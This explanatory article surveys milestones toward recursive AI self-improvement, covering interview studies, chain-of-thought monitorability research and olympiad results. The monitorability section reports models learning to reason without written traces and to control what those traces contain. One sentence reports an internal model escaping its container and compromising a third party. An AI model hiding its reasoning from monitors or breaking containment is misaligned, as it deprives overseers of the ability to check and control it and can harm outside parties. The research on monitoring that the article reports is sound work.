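# Measurable Milestones on the Way to Recursive AI Improvement

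## What recursive improvement is, and what a milestone is for

Recursive improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which is then better at building the next one. Much of the literature calls it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the full process, though the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models already use them to help make new ones.

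A milestone is an observable event or a measured value, named in advance, that people take as a sign of progress toward recursive improvement. Researchers have proposed, for example, a top result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an AI system training and deploying a model on its own.

### From Good's argument to current use

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and expected that once people had built the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines would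 design all the later ones. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's judgement that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

The explosion follows only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligence, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called a premise of this kind the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes it in a chronological collection of definitions. Without such a premise, the argument can fail. For example, if each improvement were half the size of the one before, even an endless series of them would add up to only twice the first.

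In Cunningham's list, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" first appears in 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. Writers now more often use it for a company's whole research effort, with AI doing a growing share of the work. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set the threshold at systems that could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such a system could be much less capable than Good's machine, since it would not need skill in poetry or law.

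Usage still varies. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote the same month, uses the maximalist sense and adds that "we are not there yet". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model development, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Two companies in the same position could therefore make opposite claims about whether they have achieved recursive improvement.

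### How a frontier model is made, and where AI helps

Building a frontier model involves six kinds of work: choosing ideas, writing code, pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment. They overlap, and a bad result at a late stage sends people back to an earlier one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the work by job instead. It reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. AI appears to help most with the engineering.

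Choosing ideas is still mostly human work. Researchers decide which changes to the data, model design or training method to test, and usually start at small scale because full-sized runs are expensive. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

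By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Human review of that code has become a bottleneck.

Pre-training is the first, large training run, in which the model learns from general data, mostly text, by predicting what comes next. Developers use AI models to filter training data and to keep training systems running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

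Post-training is the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour and skills. Developers increasingly get their improvements from these stages, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. In much of post-training, the model practises tasks in small simulated environments and receives a score for each attempt. One company employee at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone. AI models also grade the attempts.

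Developers also use AI graders during evaluation, when they test a model for skill and for danger. The next stage is deployment, when the model is put into use. Toner and colleagues report that a company's own researchers tend to get a new model before the public does. Those researchers then use it as a tool for making the next one.

### Assistance, autonomy and compounding

People who say AI is "improving itself" may mean any of three things, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

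Assistance means that people do the research and AI speeds up parts of it. This is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

Autonomy means that AI does the research alone, from picking the question to judging the answer. In public demonstrations so far, AI has worked within limits that people set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, which generated ideas, ran experiments and drafted manuscripts within research environments that its makers supplied. Such work does not establish open-ended self-improvement.

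Improvement is recursive only if it compounds, meaning that each generation is better than the last at improving the next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes the products of research from the research process. Current agents (AI models that use tools to work through many steps on their own) can make model training more efficient, but this does not make the research process that found the saving more efficient. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field by Wen (2026), adds that repeated optimisation is not by itself recursive improvement. A program may tune a model a thousand times without getting better at tuning. Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

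At an imaginary company, staff take twelve months to make each new model. If AI assistants cut that to eight months and it stays at eight for the next two models, the company has had a one-off gain from assistance. If AI takes over all of the work but still needs twelve months every time, the work is autonomous but the gains aren't compounding. If the time falls from twelve months to eight, then five, then three, the gains may well be compounding, whether or not people are still involved. Development time is only a rough sign, because extra computing power can also shorten it, and because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so even a steady eight months may take better and better researchers.

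So gains can compound before AI is autonomous. In one of the futures Anthropic sketches, they compound while people continue to set research directions. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind think a partial loop is plausibly at work already, as AI creates or selects better training data for the next generation of models.

Others doubt the whole idea. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called it "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, arguing that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection is serious for a system that does everything by itself, but weaker for a company in which people still buy the chips and run the tests while AI does a growing share of the rest.

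### Why people want milestones

Recursive improvement will probably not begin on a particular day. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the automation of AI research in general is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, that in some sense it is already happening, and that almost all of it will take place out of public view.

Secrecy worries people as much as the gradualness does. Sarma and colleagues found that the leading companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models trace back to AI's ideas. Outsiders may come to know even less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected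 companies to keep their research-capable models to themselves. Toner and colleagues describe how progress inside a company could then accelerate enormously, with few visible effects outside until the resulting systems go into use.

People also disagree about how near recursive improvement is. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's published charts show research getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous". Bentley, in the Live Science article, questioned whether experiments in which one AI system improves another model offer a credible route to recursive improvement. More data may not settle the disagreement because, as Toner and colleagues observed at their workshop, each side can fit the other's evidence into its own view. When people who expect slow progress point out that models struggle to operate a mouse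 and keyboard, those who expect fast progress reply that better software tools will fix that. When those who expect fast progress cite the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, the sceptics answer that these tasks are easy to specify and check, and that the remaining ones are different in kind.

A forecaster who names a milestone in advance, stating what would count as progress and by when, cannot so easily reinterpret the result afterwards, although people may still argue over what the milestone implies. Genewein and colleagues describe tracking such indicators as a relatively modest measure that may bring disproportionate benefits for forecasting.

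### Four questions to ask of a milestone

A friend plans to run a marathon and announces, three weeks before the race, that she has just run 30 kilometres. That only partly measures what matters, since the race is 42 kilometres long and the last ten are the hard ones. The result may not hold up if she repeats the run or someone scores it differently, because her watch may have overcounted and a second run on a measured course might come out at 27. It gives three weeks' warning, whereas her result on the day would come too late for more training. Outsiders can see it only if she shares the record of the run.

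Recursive improvement depends on whether AI speeds up AI research and whether the gain compounds, but many milestones measure something related instead. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even a true gain in one stage of the work need not shorten the whole development cycle. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI models, have a related weakness. Toner and colleagues point out that they underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context and offer no easy measure of success.

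A result can depend on which cases the testers chose. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the person's move had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says it picked the 129 moments because the human choice left room for improvement, but a reader who saw only the 64% figure would greatly overestimate the model's research judgement, its ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

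Warning signs are usually divided into leading indicators, which appear before the event of interest, and lagging indicators, which appear only once it is under way. Toner and colleagues treat benchmarks as potentially leading, because a system can do a task before anyone relies on it to, and signs from inside companies, such as changes in hiring, as potentially lagging. They also arrange research tasks on a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas up to setting strategy. Evidence about the top of the ladder may not arrive until shortly before full automation. Their partial remedy is to measure how fast AI systems climb the lower rungs. This helps only if the upper rungs require more of the same abilities, which the two camps dispute.

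Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues give several reasons why those releases are patchy: collecting the information takes resources, the details can be commercially sensitive, and a company may pick figures that support a story for investors. Outside assessments solve only part of this problem. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to assess how far AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, and METR reported in November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, because it might have helped other companies develop similar techniques. At the start of 2026, Toner and colleagues also judged that recent legal transparency measures in the European Union and California did little to reveal indicators of research automation.

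## Interviews: the milestones researchers proposed

Companies release little about how their research is changing, but some of their researchers will talk to outsiders who promise anonymity. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about the automation of AI research and asked which milestones would show that it was speeding up AI progress. Two smaller, earlier interview studies by others help explain why the answers varied so much.

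### Who took part, and how the study worked

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and contacting the authors. Eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. The interviewers found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

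Seven of the 25 were research scientists at frontier AI companies, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Two worked at other big technology companies, two at nonprofits, and one had founded a start-up. Field and colleagues call them all "leading researchers", a generous description given the number of students.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions about what automated AI research would look like, what companies would do with it and what risks it would bring. To identify milestones, the interviewers asked for signs of a rapid acceleration or a paradigm shift in AI. When participants made a prediction, the interviewers often asked what evidence would change their minds. The interviewers defined research-automating AI loosely, as systems that contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models, a standard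 that a good coding assistant might meet. Perhaps as a result, some participants named signs that AI could do research at all, and others named signs that research was already accelerating.

Severin Field then read the transcripts and labelled the ideas that recurred. He did this alone, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have agreed. To group participants by their views on particular questions, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and let it answer "unsure".

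A count of three means that an idea came up in three transcripts. The other 22 participants may well have agreed with it, since nobody asked them all to rate the same list. The sample wasn't random either, and people who have published on recursive improvement probably take it more seriously than most. Field and colleagues don't claim to show a consensus among AI researchers and describe their findings as a snapshot. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) was less careful, reporting that all but two of the 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Only two clearly dismissed recursive improvement, but 16 transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth.

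### The proposals

Milestones, or evidence that would considerably change the participant's view, came up in 22 of the 25 interviews. The table lists the main proposals. "One quoted" means Field and colleagues quote or describe one person's proposal without giving a count.

| Proposed milestone | Transcripts | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor in China |
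| | | A task that takes a person 40 hours | Frontier-company scientist |
| Existence proofs | 5 | A model with 7 billion parameters, trained almost without human help | Nonprofit researcher |
| | | Top results in mathematics or programming olympiads | Several participants |
| Productivity growth | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers | Several participants |
| Uplift | 3 | Researchers get ten times as much done | Nonprofit researcher |
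| Capable models kept internal | 2 | Many very advanced systems in use only inside companies | Forecasting researcher |
| Loss of insight into models | One quoted | Models stop producing readable reasoning | Frontier-company scientist |
| New training methods | One quoted | AI proposes a new kind of post-training and verifies it at 30 billion parameters | PhD student |
| Judging ideas | One quoted | Rising scores at evaluating research ideas in an unfamiliar field | Big-technology-company researcher |
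| More even abilities | One quoted | A smaller gap between, say, mathematics and creative writing | Start-up founder |

The professor who proposed 10,000 correct lines of code as a milestone reasoned that a model able to write them could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library AI researchers use to build and train models. This is a demanding test of reliability. If each line independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 10,000 were right would be about 1 in 22,000. A real agent can run its code and fix what fails, so its errors don't have to accumulate this way, but it would have to be very good at finding them.

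The 40-hour task comes from METR's work on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The scientist who suggested the milestone assumed that the horizon doubles every four months and that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which would put the milestone 20 months out, in spring 2027. Few of the other proposals come with a date. However, the horizon may no longer be measurable by then. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, notes that the trend is getting harder to measure because tasks that take people several days are hard to assemble.

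An existence proof is a single demonstration that something can be done, even if not reliably. The nonprofit researcher wanted to see a carefully prompted AI system train a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human intervention. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Such a demonstration is appealing largely because anyone can understand it, but its makers may have failed 50 times before it worked. In his essay, Field counts some of the proposed milestones as passed. He cites olympiad results and several autonomous research systems. In one, built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Karpathy's system falls short of the nonprofit researcher's example if the agent is only improving a training setup that a person made.

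The PhD student proposed a milestone that requires more originality. An AI system would have to devise the next general approach to post-training and confirm that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The student would also have accepted a method that made pre-training significantly more efficient, which they expected within one or two years. Either result would show AI improving the process that makes AI models, though the gain from a single new method could be a one-off.

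The nonprofit researcher preferred to measure uplift, which is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. The researcher wanted someone to measure it directly at frontier companies, and suggested a tenfold uplift as the milestone. Research as a whole would speed up by less than tenfold, because projects also include time spent waiting for experiments to run. If a team spends 40% of a project waiting and AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the project takes 46% of its former time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

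Other participants would look at productivity growth as a whole. One scientist at a frontier company thought of AI as an addition to the labour supply, with no sharp line between helping with research and automating it. Others would draw the line where companies stop needing researchers, which is a lagging indicator.

### Clear path or major obstacles

Participants proposed different milestones partly because they disagreed about how much AI still lacks. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Participants disagreed about whether present methods will be enough to reach that last stage. According to Field, 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed the question expected scaling trends to continue until AI systems can match the work of human AI researchers.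 Sceptics more often thought AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity, or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path, while academics' views varied widely. One professor expected that AI, given enough computing power, would search through the many choices that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

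The participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers have watched their own models overtake earlier expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies in the first place. Companies also need to impress investors. In universities, peer review rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These factors may explain the divide, but they don't show which group is right. The groups are also small, with seven current company researchers and nine academics.

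Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from devising it, and often expected devising it to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that having ideas was easy, since a model can generate any number of them, but that discarding the bad ones was hard. The PhD student who proposed the post-training milestone said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even people with decades of experience struggle to pick the exceptional ideas.

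People on the two sides of this disagreement would be persuaded by different milestones. One frontier-company scientist thought that a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough at AI research. On that view, longer tasks and larger bodies of correct code are direct signs of progress. Someone who thinks research judgement is a different kind of ability could watch AI pass every coding milestone and still expect it to stall. The most informative milestones are those on which the two sides would make different predictions, such as a new post-training method that came from AI, or a test of judging ideas in a field whose papers the model never saw. These are also the hardest to score, because there is no answer key for which hypotheses will matter, and it may take years to confirm that an idea is good.

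Even perfect judgement might not be enough. Participants in 11 interviews mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and those in five mentioned data.

### The split over red lines

Some people want to attach consequences to milestones. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments if anyone crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw practical difficulties.

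The main difficulty, the forecasting researcher explained, is that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. Suppose a government chose the 10,000 correct lines of code as its red line. Inspectors could check whether a model had produced them, but a model might pass the test without speeding up the company's research, or fail it and still speed up the research. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to the worry, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it. One participant pointed out that even improving a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, might count as self-improvement.

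Timing is another problem. A former frontier-company scientist thought a threshold would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Another scientist, currently at a frontier company, expected any threshold set now to look silly later because AI may cross it without great consequences. A third participant, also at a frontier company, called verification "a nightmare".

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and often said so unprompted. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more outside visibility into the models companies use internally. Such reports would be useful whichever camp is right about the path ahead, because nobody would have to decide in advance which milestone matters most.

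### Two earlier interview studies

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. Four had developed large language models at frontier companies or in leading open-source projects. Owen asked the interviewees to describe their work and predict how much of it AI would take over in the next five years.

Two of the eight researchers expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of a researcher's work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one of them thought a 20 to 50% productivity gain from assistants would be optimistic. All eight expected automation to begin with coding and debugging, and none thought it would focus on forming hypotheses or analysing results within the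 five years.

Owen also showed the participants two test tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time. In one, an agent has to replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that weighs pieces of the input against each other) with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then fine-tune the model and measure its performance. In the other, the agent has to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Five of the eight participants said that AI that could do the first kind of work would significantly accelerate research, and six said the same of the second.

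The two participants who were pessimistic about automation also doubted that success on these tasks would mean much. One participant thought the first kind of work would take up 60% of their time, while another estimated hours or days in a project lasting months. So participants disagreed partly about how useful these abilities would be, which a better benchmark score can't settle. Five participants said they would rather measure how much more productive researchers become when they use AI tools.

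In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson describe interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked the five to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each with that employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast, and left aside the question of when automation would arrive. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour. Its computing power for experiments would keep growing only at the usual rate, and running the copies would use none of it.

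| Researcher | Usual progress, and the time it would take in the scenario | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2 to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10x; 2.5 to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3x; 5 to 10x |

Every estimate is far below 900, mainly because experiments take time and computing power. AI could save some of that time by avoiding bugs, choosing better experiments and running smaller ones, but the participants disagreed about how much. One noted that small experiments can mislead. Training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, two small early language models, even though it works on their larger successors. If so, a result at 30 billion parameters, which the PhD student in the later study wanted, is better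 evidence than a success on a tiny model.

The researchers also differed on whether gains compound. Researchers 1 and 5 gave larger speed-ups for longer periods, as we'd expect if gains built on each other. Researcher 4's speed-up shrinks over longer periods from tenfold to about threefold, which could happen if the easy discoveries ran out. I wouldn't rely heavily on five rough guesses about a hypothetical company, and the researchers stressed their uncertainty. Forethought adds that the five came from existing professional networks and probably represent people who expect fairly quick progress.

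In all three studies, researchers tended to think that running experiments would be easier to automate than choosing which ones to run. Participants in Field's study, the latest, seem to expect more autonomy than those in Owen's. Most of Field's participants described a path to AI that works by itself, while most of Owen's expected better assistants. But the two groups were different people answering different questions, so the apparent change may come from who was interviewed.

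### Loss of insight into a model's reasoning

Three of the proposals in the 2025 interviews concern conditions around AI research, and later events are relevant to each. The frontier-company scientist who worried about losing insight into models described three steps. First, people can't understand at all how a model works. Second, the model stops using a chain of thought, the written reasoning that current models produce before they answer or act. Third, it achieves things it couldn't explain to people however hard it tried, much as nobody could explain a language model to a ten-year-old.

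Researchers were already concerned about the second step. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described readable reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a useful but fragile opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave. At first the evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there.

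By November the outlook had worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examined two abilities that could undermine monitoring: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better or have certain changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can increase the model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

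The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one test, the models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

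Some of this comes from deliberate design choices. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before they produce each piece of written reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, and may leave less for people to read. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about whether people could still follow the models' reasoning. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the first two authors listed on the 2025 paper on readable reasoning. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which the researchers dispute.

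So the second step is under way but not complete, since models still write out reasoning and people still learn from it. It is an indirect milestone for recursive improvement, because whether people can read a model's reasoning doesn't determine how good the model is at AI research. Losing readable reasoning would matter more for checking other milestones. If an AI system appears to have found a better training method, its written reasoning is one of the few ways to see whether it came up with the idea or copied it.

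### Capable models kept internal

The forecasting researcher would have taken it as a sign of rapid acceleration if companies used many of their most advanced systems only internally. Half of the interviewees who gave clear answers expected this, according to the paper's main text, but the abstract reports 17 of all 25 and includes governments as well as companies. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the larger number may include people who expected a mixture of public and internal use.

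The most common reason against release, given in 12 transcripts, was that a company wouldn't want to hand its competitors a research tool. In ten, researchers mentioned limited computing power, because a chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. Ten transcripts also included a reason for release, which was financial pressure from the need to earn revenue and keep investors happy.

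Since then, delayed release has become common. AISI warned in a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November 2026, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Outsiders sometimes learn of these models by accident. Field gives the example of an internal OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026 and compromised a third party. At other times the companies disclose the models themselves. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele* mentions an Anthropic mathematician's announcement that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

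Keeping a model internal does not by itself show that rapid acceleration has begun. It is evidence of acceleration if the company does so because the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, but companies may have other reasons. HotNews.ro, relaying an Axios report based on more than 20 sources, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly fear that the most advanced models may never be safe enough to release. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did when it temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. To use this milestone, outsiders would need to know why a company held a model back and how much of its computing power went to the model's research, and companies rarely publish either.

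### More even abilities

The start-up founder observed that AI models are "spiky", meaning that they are excellent at some things, such as mathematics, and much weaker at others, such as creative writing. The founder thought rapid acceleration would become more likely if these gaps closed, because a model would no longer get stuck on the parts of self-improvement it was bad at.

There seems to be no established measure of evenness, so it is hard to say how far the gaps have closed. Field argues that AI research skills will pull ahead of other abilities because a computer can check automatically whether code works, companies are deliberately building AI researchers, and improvements in AI feed back into the tools that produce the next ones. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a forum post from 2025, goes further and argues that companies serious about winning won't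 prioritize unrelated abilities while they can still accelerate their research. If that is right, recursive improvement could begin while models' abilities are becoming more uneven, since a model doesn't need unrelated skills, such as writing good short stories, to train its successor.

The founder's argument is stronger if we apply it only to the abilities that AI research needs. If a model writes flawless code but can't tell which experiment is worth running, a person will still have to choose. Discussing the imaginary company, one researcher in Forethought's study said that real AI systems would probably be much better than people at some things and worse at others. An evaluator could track evenness in this narrower sense by testing one model on each kind of research work, from debugging to choosing a research direction, and watching whether its lowest score approaches its highest.

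## Competition results: olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best young mathematicians. Each country enters up to six contestants, who work alone. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each solution earns up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

Contestants must write proofs, which human experts grade. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. Gold medals go to roughly the top 8% of contestants, silver to the next 16% and bronze to the next 24%. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how other contestants do, and it fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical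 Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

### A forecast from 2021

Several of Field's interviewees named top olympiad results as a milestone, but AI systems had reached gold-medal scores shortly before the interviews. Older forecasts are more useful for judging what such a result implies, because forecasters made them before anyone knew the outcome.

An early target was the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for an AI system that could win a gold medal. Its rules set a time limit and required the developers to release the system as open source before the first day of the contest. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the challenge to make their disagreement about AI progress more specific. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict.

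In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest could win gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that such a system would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

If progress is smooth, people should usually be able to see a big advance coming. In early 2022, OpenAI's newest theorem prover had solved two olympiad problems, so a gold medal within four years would have been a big advance. Christiano thought his picture of the future was clear enough that he would be justified in being surprised if it happened. Someone who expects breakthroughs to come with little warning has less reason to rule one out.

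Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He said it might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that gold would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on how much engineering effort people put into a problem and less on the steady growth of machine-learning systems.

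He did not think the bet could settle much. His estimate was mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and a leap in a neglected field is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded ones. AI research at frontier companies is extremely crowded, so this caveat applies fully to recursive improvement.

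The two forecasts were also close together. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky deserves twice as much credit for the result. If no system had reached gold, Christiano's 92% would have beaten Yudkowsky's 84% by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano put this in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit for winning, while Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit. Christiano would have preferred a larger set of bets.

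Christiano thought gold was twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem, largely because of luck. AI systems had four attempts, and in some years a contestant can win gold without solving a very hard problem. In the comments on the post, a jury member of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave the 2015 olympiad as an example. A program built for a few standard types of problem might have scored 35 points that year and still been far from able to solve problem 6.

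AI reached gold in the last of the four years, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. He and Yudkowsky had worded the bet slightly differently, so on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* he had asked that it depend on what a system built before the contest could do, rather than on the state of AI at the end of 2025. As late as April 2025, traders in a similar market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, put the chance of gold that summer at 43%.

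### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

| Year | System | Points | Unsolved | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Problems 3 and 5 | A computer, for AlphaProof's three proofs |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Problem 6 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Problem 6 | IMO coordinators |
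| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | None | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | None | IMO organisers, according to a press report |

The 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, did only mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Luong and Lockhart of Google DeepMind acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and that the systems then needed two to three days of computation.

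AlphaProof's most impressive result was problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. The problem asks for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. People solve it by establishing general facts about such functions and building on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over until it had worked through a long list of cases. Epoch AI found that none of the seven solutions in the organisers' grading guide looks like AlphaProof's. The two problems it failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and neither seems to have a solution that a machine can reach through this kind of repetitive work.

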